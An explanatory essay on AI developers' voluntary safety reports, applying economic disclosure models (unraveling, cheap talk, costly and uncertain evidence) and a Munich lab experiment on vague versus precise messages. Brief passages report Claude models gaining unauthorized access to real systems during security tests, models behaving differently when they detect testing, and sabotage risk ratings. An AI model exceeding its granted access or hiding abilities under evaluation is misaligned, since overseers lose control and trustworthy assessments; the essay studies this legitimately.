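# Verifiable disclosure and the precision of AI developers' voluntary safety reports

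## What do AI developers report about safety?

AI developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train and release large AI models. They also publish reports on the dangers of their models, such as whether a model could act against the wishes of the people running it or help someone build a biological weapon. A developer knows far more about its model than a report's readers do, and it mostly chooses the tests, the wording and the amount of detail. Economists typically describe this kind of situation in terms of a *sender*, who has information, and a *receiver*, who has to act on what the sender passes on. The sender can often prove a claim, but may also say nothing or be imprecise. Here the developer is the sender, and the receivers are the users, investors, officials and specialists who read the reports.

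### Three kinds of document

A *safety framework* is a developer's standing policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given level of dangerous ability, called a *capability threshold*. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. A current example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8. Its core is a table that lists capability thresholds with the safeguards Anthropic plans for itself and those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. One threshold is AI that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic does not promise to adopt the industry-wide safeguards, writing that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

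A *system card* is published with a specific model and covers its capabilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, is more than 200 pages long and covers topics including coding benchmarks, child safety and trials of the model's help with virology. Anthropic ran every test itself except where the card names an outside tester, such as the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic also says in the card whether Opus 4.6 crosses the framework's thresholds.

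The *periodic risk report* comes out at regular intervals rather than with each model release. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months that explains what its models can do, how those capabilities could lead to catastrophe, which safeguards are meant to prevent that, and how much risk remains. The most recent is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August 14, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) puts at 186 pages. As that headline suggests, a risk report can cover models that have no system card because the company has not released them.

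When Anthropic (2026) introduced its risk report format in February, it promised reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The August report nonetheless gives its headline verdicts in words: "low", "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely". According to a blogger's summary, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings (roughly, the danger that a model people rely on heavily sabotages the work they give it) went from "very low" to "low". Those two phrases alone do not show how much worse the new rating is.

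### One test, five sentences

Suppose a company tests whether a model called Heron will help someone make a toxic gas. Testers type 400 requests, and a chemist marks each answer as a failure if it contains usable help. Heron fails 3 times, and the company now has to write about the result.

A sentence about this test is *true* if it matches what happened, and *verifiable* if someone could check it and discover if it were false. Its *precision* is how much it rules out. In this toy case, that can be measured by counting how many of the 401 possible results, from 0 to 400 failures, the sentence excludes.

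A statement can be precise, true or verifiable without being all three. "3 failures in 400" is precise, but it would be false if the real number were 30. "Fewer than half of the attempts failed" is true and easy to check against the logs, but too vague to be of much use. If the company's chief scientist privately puts the chance of a disaster at 2%, a report of that opinion is precise, but nobody else can check that the scientist holds it.

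A developer's safety report can also be sincere and still be wrong. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and rud.is describes its new verdict on chemical and biological weapons as a retroactive downgrade. Anthropic may have been honest when it wrote the old verdict.

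Now the sentences the company might choose.

The statement "We take this risk seriously" is consistent with all 401 outcomes, because it describes an attitude and nobody could use a log to disprove it. Economists use the term *cheap talk* for statements that are free to make and that nobody can check.

It is hard to say what "the risk is very low" rules out. One reader takes "very low" to mean one in a million and another takes it to mean one in a hundred. Unless the company says which it means, an auditor with every log still cannot call the sentence false. The sentence also goes beyond the test to risk in the world, which depends on how many people would try and how much harm would follow, and 400 typed requests measure neither. Real reports use the phrase, as when Anthropic argued in its February 2026 sabotage report on Opus 4.6 that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible",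 which at least excludes zero.

The meaning of "below our threshold" depends on how another document defines the threshold. If Heron's developer has fixed it at 10% of attempts in this test, the statement rules out 361 of the 401 possible outcomes, and anyone with the logs can check it. If the threshold is "significant help to a person with basic training", somebody has to judge whether the model meets it, and that person usually works for the company. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores above which Anthropic's benchmark tasks could no longer rule this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully do that job. Anthropic acknowledged that ruling the thresholds out with confidence "is becoming increasingly difficult".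 The meaning also depends on which edition of the framework applies. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, between its first risk report in February and its second in August, so "below" refers to a different threshold in each report.

The company's claim that "the failure rate is under 5%" is specific enough to contradict in principle but hard to check. It allows 20 outcomes in 400 attempts, from 0 failures to 19. An outsider who gets Heron to fail in 8% of attempts has not refuted it, because the company can answer that it meant other requests, an earlier version, or the model behind its filters. It is also unclear whether the 5% describes the 400 attempts or is a forecast about the next million.

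"3 failures in 400 attempts, by this method" is consistent with only one test result. If the developer also publishes the method (the requests, the version of the model and the rules for marking), an auditor can recount the failures from the logs, and another laboratory with access to the same version can repeat the test. The statement still rules out other results only in that test. More skilled attackers might do better, so a description of the method has to include *elicitation*, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities may stay hidden even in a fully described test.

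The number of incidents a developer reports also depends on where it searched. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which staff found in August while assembling material for the outside evaluator METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. The original count was precise and apparently sincere, but it was incomplete. Because Anthropic described the search, readers can see why it missed the fourth incident and judge how likely a fifth is.

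### Reassurance without a false sentence

In a hypothetical second test of Heron, two chemists spend two days with a copy of the model from which engineers have removed the trained refusals. They get usable help in 21 of 50 attempts. Heron's developer publishes only this: "Heron failed in 3 of 400 attempts, by single typed requests. This is below our threshold." Both sentences are true and verifiable, and the first describes its test as precisely as possible. A reader could still conclude that Heron is nearly useless to a poisoner, which the company's own evidence contradicts.

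*Misleading reassurance* occurs when a report leaves receivers believing the risk is lower than the sender's own evidence supports, even if every sentence in it is true. The sender need not intend to mislead. A developer whose honest tests missed a flaw has not misled anyone in this sense, because the standard is what the sender knew. Whether a report misleads also depends on the receiver. Someone who reads "single typed requests" and immediately wonders what two chemists could do over a weekend is not misled by the same text.

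A developer can conceal an unfavorable result by leaving out a test or by describing the result vaguely, which works even when there is only one test. If Heron had failed 38 times in 400, a rate of 9.5% against a limit of 10%, "below our threshold" would still have been true, and few readers would have guessed how close it was.

Some reporting practices counter selective reporting. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several versions from different points in training, including some without safety training, and used all their scores in its assessment of dangerous capabilities. A similar practice would have put Heron's chemists into the report.

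The August risk report provides a case that nearly fits the definition. Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to assess how honest the report was. According to a Russian-language news article, *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), the review rated the report as mostly candid, but rated one section as more reassuring than the full record allows and criticized the report for omitting the most informative incident. A language model's opinion of its maker's report is weak evidence, but Anthropic's response is stronger because the company called the criticism fair and published it.

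### Who reads the reports

Readers differ in what they have to decide and in what else they can find out. Most users only decide whether to use a product, and few will read 186 pages to do so. Anthropic (2026) also publishes a short Public Benefit Report for a general audience. In its foreword, Daniela Amodei writes of the company's progress that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". Users can try out a chatbot themselves, but they have little information about catastrophic risk beyond what developers report, because they cannot run a weapons trial.

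Developers have the opposite incentive when they write for investors. Lawyers normally list everything that could go wrong, so that no shareholder can sue later. Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing on October 26, 2026, and Infobae's *Anthropic advirtió a los inversores que su IA es un riesgo* (2026) reports that the list of risks runs from page 26 to page 120. Infobae's writer counts at least four "risks" in the list that had already happened that year, including the break-ins. A warning that something *could* happen is true whether or not it has, so a long list of warnings may rule out as little as a reassuring adjective does. Such warnings now have a larger audience, since the share sale of November 19 raised more than $81 billion, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*.

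*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that the officials who decide whether to intervene start from an inherent information deficit. It proposes that developers give governments details of training and upcoming models that competitors and outside experts would not see. Officials can also respond to what developers tell them. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about the break-ins, the Office of Rep. Casar, of the US House of Representatives, focused on what was missing from the company's answer. The office pointed out that Anthropic had begun reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and that nothing in the answer suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Economists would call this a skeptical reading because it takes into account the sender's reasons for leaving things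 out.

Specialists read safety reports to assess their methods, and a few have access to more information than the public. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers had five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version of its February risk report, along with answers to more than two dozen questions. Other readers rely on such reviewers' verdicts instead of checking the reports themselves.

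### What "voluntary" means

Companies wrote the first safety frameworks voluntarily, and lawmakers then built on them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as examples. Bengio and colleagues still describe most risk management initiatives as voluntary, with a few jurisdictions beginning to require some practices by law. Developers are therefore no longer free to publish nothing, but reporting is still voluntary in that they decide most of the contents, including which tests to run, where to set thresholds and whether to give the verdict as a number or an adjective.

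Anthropic calls its scaling policy "our voluntary framework" and deals with statutory requirements, such as SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, in separate compliance documents. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a complaint from the critic Nathan Calvin that the compliance framework is weaker than the scaling policy and contains nothing binding about models that the company uses only internally. If Calvin is right, what outsiders learn from Anthropic about those models depends largely on a policy that Anthropic can rewrite, and often does. Version 3.4 is the ninth version since September 2023 and the fifth in 2026.

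The same policy gives the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer the final say on each risk report. They may redact passages, for instance to protect trade secrets or public safety, but Anthropic commits to disclosing that each redaction exists. The policy requires outside review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body within Anthropic's governance, asks for it. It also requires outside review when a report both covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and is so heavily redacted that an outsider could not judge its conclusions.

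Reviews outside that rule happen on terms that the two sides agree on. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, using only Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers write that they changed none of their conclusions when the company checked the review before publication.

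## Why would a company disclose bad news?

A developer that is free to leave out a mediocre result may still do better by publishing it. If readers know that the developer has a result and could prove it, they will take its absence as a sign that the result is bad. Economists explained this reasoning in 1981 and call it *unraveling*.

### Six levels of quality

Suppose a company's product has a whole-number quality from 0 to 5. For an AI model, 5 would mean the least dangerous. Receivers consider all six levels equally likely. The company knows the level and can either prove it for free or say nothing, but it cannot lie. Receivers then pay a price equal to the quality they expect. Economists call a company with quality 4 "type 4".

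If every type stays silent, receivers expect the average, 2.5. Type 5 can get 5 by proving its quality, so it discloses. Now only types 0 to 4 stay silent. Their average is 2, so type 4 discloses too, and the process continues.

| Types still silent | What receivers expect from silence | Who speaks next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 2.5 | type 5 |
| 0 to 4 | 2 | type 4 |
| 0 to 3 | 1.5 | type 3 |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | type 2 |
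| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | type 1 |
| 0 | 0 | nobody |

Types 3 and 4 could also have disclosed in the first round, since both are above 2.5, but the outcome would be the same. Type 0 gains nothing by disclosing, and receivers can infer its quality from its silence.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. If the label is blank, a buyer can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three". Grossman chose a monopolist who never meets the same customer twice, since that seller has the most to gain from misleading people. He asked what a law that compels disclosure adds to a law against lying, and found that under his conditions it adds nothing. If AI developers met those conditions, there would be little point in making them publish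 numbers.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved full disclosure without going through rounds. His proof concerns an *equilibrium*, where nobody can gain by changing only their own behavior and receivers' expectations are right on average. Any type can prove its quality, so in equilibrium each type is paid at least that much. Payments to the six types above therefore total at least 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Because receivers' expectations are right on average, they pay an average of 2.5 per type, or exactly 15 in total. No type can get more than its true quality, because another type would then get less than its own and would disclose its quality instead.

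### Why vagueness need not help

The company could also say something true but vague. In the standard model, a verifiable message is any set of possibilities that includes the true one. A type 4 company may say "4", "at least 2" or "2, 4 or 5", but not "5". *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) takes this model from *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986).

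If receivers hear "2, 4 or 5", they can rule out type 5, which would have done better by saying "5". They can then rule out type 4, which would have done better by saying "4", so only type 2 remains. This is the same unraveling, but within a single message. A *full skeptic* reads every message this way and assumes the worst case it permits. Facing a full skeptic, type 4 does best with a message whose worst case is 4, so "at least 4" works as well as "exactly 4".

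Unraveling therefore predicts that receivers will learn the truth, but not that companies will publish exact numbers. In Milgrom's example, a seller says that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, and a buyer might infer that it doesn't exceed the standard by much. In the earlier example of the AI model Heron, the company's limit was 10% of 400 attempts, so "below our threshold" could mean anything up to 39 failures, and a fully skeptical receiver would assume 39. A company with only 3 failures would lose a lot by saying only that it was below the threshold.

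Milgrom and Roberts asked whether receivers need several competing senders to learn the truth. They found that one sender may be enough if the receiver is strategically sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and what the sender wants. Otherwise even competition is not generally enough, although it can help when the senders' interests are sufficiently opposed. Knowing the relevant variables is a demanding condition for readers of AI safety reports, who would have to know which tests matter before they could notice that one was missing.

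### When nobody can check

Unraveling also depends on the company being unable to lie. If type 0 can write "5" as easily as type 5 can, every type will write "5" and receivers will still expect 2.5.

Cheap talk can convey information when the sender and receiver want similar things. In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model, the sender wants the receiver's estimate to be somewhat too high, but not as high as possible. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and every company wants receivers to overestimate it by 10 points. Companies cannot credibly report exact numbers, because a company at 30 would claim 40. They can credibly use two words, with companies below 30 saying "low" and the rest saying "high". Receivers take "low" to mean 15 and "high" to mean 65, the averages of the two groups. A company at 30 wants an estimate of 40, which is 25 points from either, so it is indifferent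 between the words. Companies below 30 prefer "low" and those above prefer "high", so receivers interpret both words correctly. Companies with this bias cannot credibly use three words with different meanings, and if they want to be overrated by 25 points or more, even two words convey nothing.

An AI developer shares some of its readers' interests, since it would also suffer in a catastrophe. Its unverifiable adjectives may therefore carry some coarse information. Concern for its reputation may not keep it honest, though. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, found that an expert who wants to seem well informed typically does not want to report truthfully what they observed, and can credibly convey only part of what they know.

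Imprecise wording can also turn something checkable into cheap talk. Grossman's example is a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Patients cannot easily verify this because, as Grossman asks, "what does 'best' mean?" A claim that a risk is "very low" has the same problem because, unlike "at least 4", it has no definite worst case for a full skeptic to assume.

### What the argument assumes

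For unraveling to go all the way, several things have to be true:

- People would find out if the sender lied.
- Proving the truth costs the sender nothing.
- Receivers know that the sender has the evidence.
- Receivers respond to every small improvement in what they believe.
- The sender always gains from looking better, and receivers know this.
- Receivers think about why the sender might be silent or vague.

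AI developers only partly meet the condition about lying. Grossman's diamond seller guarantees the weight in writing, and the buyer can return the stone if it is too light. A developer's test logs usually stay inside the company, so outsiders often have to take its counts on trust. Grossman suggests that a warranty against breakdown can replace proof when buyers cannot verify quality but can see whether the product breaks down. A warranty does not help much here, because the damage from a catastrophe could exceed the value of everything the developer owns.

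Whether real people are skeptical enough is a question for experiments. The other conditions can fail even when every receiver reasons perfectly.

### Disclosure that costs something

In 1983, Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost of disclosure to the model. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and disclosing it costs the company 10, perhaps because competitors learn something.

If every company is silent, receivers expect 50. Companies above 60 gain by speaking, since they get more than 50 even after paying the cost. The companies still silent range from 0 to 60 and average 30, so those above 40 speak. Receivers then expect 20 from a silent company, and those above 30 speak. The cutoff keeps falling, to 25, then 22.5, but never goes below 20.

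Let t be the cutoff at the end point. A company at t must be indifferent between disclosing, which leaves it with t − 10, and staying silent, which earns it the average of the companies below it, t/2.

t − 10 = t/2, so t = 20

When disclosure costs 10, companies below 20 stay silent, and receivers expect a silent company to be at 10 on average. A company at 30 discloses because it keeps 20 after the cost, which is more than the 10 it would get by staying silent. A company at 15 would keep only 5, so it stays silent. The cutoff is twice the cost, so a cost of 50 would raise it to 100 and no company would disclose.

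Receivers are right on average here, but not about each company. Companies between 0 and 10, a tenth of the total, look better than they are. This is misleading reassurance by the definition used earlier, even though nobody has made a false statement or a mistake in reasoning.

The cutoff also depends on how precise the evidence is. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001) cites a later result of Verrecchia's that companies with more precise information disclose more, because withholding it hurts them more.

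Disclosure does carry risks for AI developers. A description of their training methods could help competitors, and a full account of how testers got a model to help with a toxic gas could help a poisoner. The second risk is awkward because it is greatest when the news is worst. But a count such as "21 of 50 attempts succeeded" gives a poisoner very little help, so the risk is a much better reason for leaving out the prompts than for leaving out the count.

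Trade secrets may also lose value. Zhu points out in the lecture slides *Verrecchia (1983)* that if the cost of disclosure falls over time, so does the cutoff, which could help explain why companies report some accounting numbers late. This suggests readers should be more willing to accept secrecy about a new model than about one competitors have caught up with.

### Evidence that may not exist

Silence is also ambiguous if the company might have no evidence. A company without evidence cannot prove that it has none, so a company with bad evidence can pretend to have none. Ronald Dye modeled this in 1985, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed the model in 1988.

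Take 200 companies. Half have no evidence, and since their quality could be anything, receivers expect 50 from them. The other 100 know their quality, which is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Disclosure is free. Suppose informed companies below some cutoff t stay silent. There are t of them, and their average quality is t/2. Together with the 100 ignorant companies, the silent group has 100 + t members, and their expected qualities add up to 100 × 50 + t × t/2. Receivers therefore expect this from a silent company:

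(5,000 + t²/2) / (100 + t)

An informed company exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent, so this has to equal t. Multiplying out gives

5,000 + t²/2 = 100t + t²

t² + 200t − 10,000 = 0

t = −100 + √20,000 ≈ 41.4

Informed companies below about 41 stay silent, and receivers expect about 41 from a silent company. About 41 of the 141 silent companies are hiding something, and each looks better than it is. This hurts the ignorant companies, because receivers would otherwise have expected 50 from them.

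Companies can withhold a lot of bad news even if readers have only a little doubt about whether they have any evidence to disclose. The same calculation gives a cutoff of about 24 if a tenth of companies have no evidence, and about 9 if only one in a hundred has none.

I think this is the condition that AI developers are furthest from meeting, and Milgrom saw the problem in his own model.

 

Milgrom noted that his proof in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Readers of a safety report have no such check. If Heron's developer never mentions the two chemists, readers cannot know that their trial took place. A developer can also believably claim ignorance, since Anthropic's own search of its transcripts at first missed a fourth break-in. That claim is less believable when a safety framework commits the developer to testing for a particular danger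 and the report omits the result.

Publishing some bad results does not prove that a company has published all of them. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) models a hedge fund that trades privately before it opens to investors. Investors do not know when it started trading, so the manager can cut off the early part of the record. In equilibrium, the manager sometimes leaves in early losses that could have been cut, but investors still cannot rule out worse losses before them. Jiang similarly argues that when a company has many possible metrics, investors can never be certain they have seen everything relevant, however much it discloses.

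Readers also have limited time. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few of the seller's results, and the seller shows the best ones. The buyer should assume that every omitted result is no better than the worst one shown. This rule is useful to anyone reading the summary of a 186-page report, but it works only if they know that results were omitted.

Even when the receiver is unsure what evidence the sender has, the sender may be unable to hide bad news. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) models a sender who gathers information in secret and has a limited ability to misreport it. In equilibrium, the receiver is as skeptical as possible and learns everything the sender discovered, though this leaves open how much a sender would choose to discover.

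### Receivers with few choices

In the original models, receivers can pay a little more for a slightly better product, but in many real decisions they have only a limited number of options. Titova and Zhang showed that senders may then be able to withhold information even if disclosure is free and everyone knows they have the information.

Suppose that officials in the six-type example can only allow or block a release, and that they allow it if they expect a quality of at least 3. Types 1 to 5 all say "at least 1". The average quality of those five types is exactly 3, so officials allow the release. Type 5 could prove its quality but would gain nothing, because it already has permission. Types 1 and 2 also get permission, though officials would have blocked them if they had known their true quality. Only type 0 is blocked, because it cannot truthfully say "at least 1".

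Full disclosure is also an equilibrium here. If officials take "at least 1" to mean 1, types 3 to 5 will prove their quality and types 1 and 2 will fail. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, found that the same setting can support full disclosure, much less disclosure, and every sender payoff in between. If officials could commit in advance to blocking anyone who does not prove a quality of at least 3, they would get the better outcome in this example. This is a reason to require precision even if readers are not naive.

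When buyers have three options, some fairly bad sellers can do better than mediocre ones. In one example from Shishkin and colleagues, quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and a buyer can buy nothing, a product, or a bundle of the product and an add-on. The buyer wants the product if expected quality is at least 50 and the add-on if it is at least 75. The seller earns twice as much from the bundle as from the product alone. The best equilibrium for the seller groups qualities from about 25 to 31 with those from about 69 to 100. This group's average quality is 75, so the buyer takes the bundle, while sellers between 31 and 69 sell only the product. It is hard to imagine a company writing "our quality is either poor or excellent", but the example shows that a rational buyer can treat some poor products like the best ones.

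Most people who read AI safety reports face yes-or-no choices, such as a user deciding whether to subscribe or an official deciding whether to intervene. Investors can respond more finely, because a share price can move by cents, but they are pricing the company's profit rather than the danger to everyone else.

### Senders who do not want to look better

Sometimes the sender gains nothing by proving the truth. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a buyer facing a monopolist. If she proves that a product is worth $80 to her, the monopolist will charge $80 and she gains nothing from the purchase. The paper finds that where full disclosure never benefits the sender, unraveling is one of many possible outcomes, which range from full disclosure to none.

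An AI developer usually wants to look safe, so its position differs from that buyer's. But it also wants customers to think its models are capable, and some abilities are both useful and dangerous. A model that is good at finding security holes is valuable to a company that wants to fix them and to a criminal who wants to exploit them. Readers may then not know whether the developer has a reason to understate an ability or to exaggerate it, and a full skeptic needs to know which end of the range is the worst case.

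### Costs that receivers cannot see

*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines the models of costs and missing evidence by giving each company its own disclosure cost, which receivers cannot observe. Verrecchia's model is the special case in which every company has the same cost, and Dye's is the case in which each company's cost is either zero or infinite, since an infinite cost prevents disclosure just as having no evidence does.

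They also show that, contrary to a common belief, full disclosure is possible even when disclosure is costly, as long as no company's cost exceeds the value of what it would reveal. In the calculation above, the fixed cost of 10 was more than companies below 10 were worth, so unraveling had to stop. If the cost were instead a tenth of each company's quality, unraveling would continue all the way to zero. For AI, the cost may well rise as quality falls, since hazardous details cost the most to publish when a model is most dangerous.

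If very bad outcomes are common enough, receivers expect so little from a silent company that even a company with bad news may prefer to disclose it despite the cost. This could apply to catastrophic risks from AI, but only if receivers penalize silence that heavily. Bertomeu and colleagues also argue that when full and partial disclosure are both possible equilibria, the one with the least disclosure is more plausible, because companies that would benefit if receivers interpreted silence more favorably can credibly propose that interpretation.

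Their model also explains why companies sometimes volunteer bad news. If every company faced the same fixed cost of disclosure, none below the cutoff would disclose. Real companies do, as Bertomeu and colleagues show with 19,060 yearly observations of whether managers published an earnings forecast. If costs differ, a company with bad news and a low cost may disclose while a company with better news and a high cost stays silent. The cost can even be negative, for example if a company expects a lawsuit or a penalty for staying silent. Measured in standard deviations of earnings per share, Bertomeu and colleagues estimate an average cost of 1.77, with a standard deviation of 4.04. If costs are normally distributed, as they assume, this implies that disclosure had a negative cost in about a third of cases.

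The same could be true of AI developers. OpenAI's disclosure of its own failure may have prompted Anthropic to search for break-ins, because people would now ask whether Anthropic's models had done the same thing, and staying silent would do Anthropic more harm.

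## What happens when a company may be vague?

Vagueness doesn't mislead fully skeptical receivers, because they take "at least 2" to mean 2. Many real readers don't reason like this. In *Spin Doctors*, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) point out that a college ranked tenth is likely to call itself a "top 10" college. The phrase helps the college only if some applicants assume it ranks somewhere around fifth.

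*Spin Doctors* uses a model and a laboratory experiment to study how companies exploit such readers and whether banning vagueness would help. The model comes mostly from Hagenbach and Koessler (2017), who compared two rules in *Simple versus rich language in disclosure games*. Under both rules, the sender (here, a company) knows the truth and may stay silent but cannot lie. The "simple" rule requires a sender who speaks to state the truth exactly, while the "rich" rule also allows any closed interval that contains it. Deversi and colleagues call these rules *precise* and *flexible*.

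### Six companies, two rules

The six equally likely types are the same as before, but receivers now guess the company's quality instead of paying for it. They want to guess correctly, and the company wants a high guess.

Some receivers are now naive, meaning that they treat each message as if it came from the average company that could have sent it. Any company can stay silent, so they guess 2.5 when a company says nothing. If they hear "2 to 5", they guess the midpoint, 3.5. The other receivers are skeptical. They know how companies behave and draw the right conclusion on average. Both kinds read "exactly 3" as 3. The company knows what share of receivers is naive, but not which kind it is facing.

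Under the flexible rule, a company of type t says "t to 5", the interval from its true quality to the top of the scale. Skeptical receivers will work out its quality through unraveling, so the company can only influence naive ones. This interval has the highest midpoint, so it works best on them. Type 0 would have to say "0 to 5", which is the same as saying nothing.

The precise rule removes this option, so a company must compare its exact quality with what it would get by staying silent. Suppose half the receivers are naive and types 0 and 1 are silent. Naive receivers guess 2.5 and skeptical ones guess 0.5, the average of the two silent types, so silence earns 1.5 on average. Type 1 would get only 1 by disclosing, so it stays silent. Type 2 would get 2, so it discloses, as do all higher types.

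No other cutoff works when half the receivers are naive. If only type 0 were silent, silence would earn 1.25 and type 1 would join it. If type 2 were silent too, silence would earn 1.75 and type 2 would prefer to disclose. In general, if n is the naive share and c is the highest silent type, then

c ≤ 2.5n + (1 − n)c/2 ≤ c + 1

The middle term is what a company gets by staying silent. Type c stays silent if the first inequality holds, and the next type discloses if the second holds. Type 0 can be the only silent type if at most 40% of receivers are naive. Types 0 and 1 can be the only silent types if 25% to 75% are naive, and type 2 can also be silent if at least two thirds are. The ranges overlap because a skeptical receiver's guess about a silent company's type depends on which types are silent, which depends on that guess.

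Here is what everyone says and guesses when half the receivers are naive:

| Quality | Flexible rule: message | Naive guess | Skeptical guess | Precise rule: message | Naive guess | Skeptical guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | silence | 2.5 | 0 | silence | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | "1 to 5" | 3 | 1 | silence | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | "2 to 5" | 3.5 | 2 | "2" | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | "3 to 5" | 4 | 3 | "3" | 3 | 3 |
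| 4 | "4 to 5" | 4.5 | 4 | "4" | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | "5" | 5 | 5 | "5" | 5 | 5 |

In the model, Deversi and colleagues measure how badly receivers do by squaring each error and taking the average, so an error of 2 counts four times as much as an error of 1. Under the flexible rule, naive receivers have a mean squared error of

(6.25 + 4 + 2.25 + 1 + 0.25 + 0) / 6 ≈ 2.29

Skeptical receivers make no errors, so the average over both kinds is about 1.15. Under the precise rule, naive receivers only go wrong about types 0 and 1:

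(6.25 + 2.25) / 6 ≈ 1.42

Skeptical receivers now misjudge each silent type by half a point, so their error is (0.25 + 0.25)/6 ≈ 0.08. The average error over both kinds of receiver is 0.75, about a third less than under the flexible rule.

### Who gains and who loses

In this example, the precise rule helps naive receivers a lot and hurts skeptical ones a little. Hagenbach and Koessler found that the two kinds of receiver prefer opposite rules. Deversi and colleagues added that the average error is lower under the precise rule, whatever the share of naive receivers.

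When nearly everyone is skeptical, a company gains so little from silence that every type except 0 discloses, and skeptics lose nothing under the precise rule. The few naive receivers are wrong only about type 0, whereas under the flexible rule they would be wrong about types 0 to 4. When nearly everyone is naive, more companies stay silent, but naive receivers still make smaller errors about types 1 to 4 than they would if those companies could be vague. With 20% naive receivers, the error is 0.21 under the precise rule and 0.46 under the flexible one; with 80%, it is 1.23 and 1.83.

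The result also usually holds when types are not equally likely. Deversi and colleagues simulated 2,250 combinations of naive shares and distributions of quality, and the precise rule did better in 2,226. In the other 24, nearly all companies were close to the top of the scale and most receivers were naive. AI could resemble those cases if nearly all models are close to harmless, but even in them the precise rule raised the error by less than 4%.

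Companies do worse on average under the precise rule than under the flexible one. When half the receivers are naive, the average guess is 3.13 under the flexible rule and 2.83 under the precise one, while true quality averages 2.5. Only naive receivers overestimate quality on average, so companies lose only because they deceive those receivers less.

The worst company, type 0, is the exception. Under the flexible rule, only type 0 has nothing good to say, so skeptical receivers correctly infer its type from its silence. Under the precise rule, type 1 is silent too, and skeptics raise their guess about type 0 from 0 to 0.5. In his doctoral thesis, which contains another version of the study, Deversi notes that sufficiently bad senders may prefer the precise rule for this reason.

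This matters for dangerous AI models because mean squared error gives a mistake about the worst type the same weight as an equal mistake about a good one. Someone who cared only about recognizing the most dangerous model would do better under the flexible rule, though only slightly here, because naive receivers guess 2.5 for type 0 under both rules.

### The Munich experiment

In the spring of 2017, Deversi and colleagues had 158 people play this game in a laboratory in Munich, 80 under the flexible rule and 78 under the precise one. Half were senders and half receivers, and each person kept the same role for 15 rounds. In each round, the computer paired every sender with a random receiver and showed the sender a number from 0 to 5. The sender chose a message or sent none, and the receiver guessed the number in steps of 0.5. Both then saw the true number, the guess and their own points.

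The points from one randomly chosen round determined each player's chance of winning €8 instead of €1. For example, if the number was 3 and the receiver guessed 4.5, the sender had a 96% chance of winning €8 and the receiver had a 79% chance. Every message had to include the true number and have no gaps, so senders could not make claims like the earlier "2, 4 or 5". Deversi and colleagues ruled out gaps partly because companies rarely make claims with gaps, and partly because such claims would alert naive receivers.

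Many senders worked out how to mislead naive receivers. Under the flexible rule, the most common message from types 2 to 5 was the one in the table above. Type 1 was the exception and stayed silent more often than it said "1 to 5". Under the precise rule, types 0 and 1 almost never disclosed, type 2 disclosed 40% of the time, and types 3 to 5 disclosed more than 80% of the time. Overall, senders disclosed in 75% of rounds under the flexible rule and 51.5% under the precise one. Both rates are somewhat lower than the 83% and 67% that the theory predicts when half the receivers are naive.

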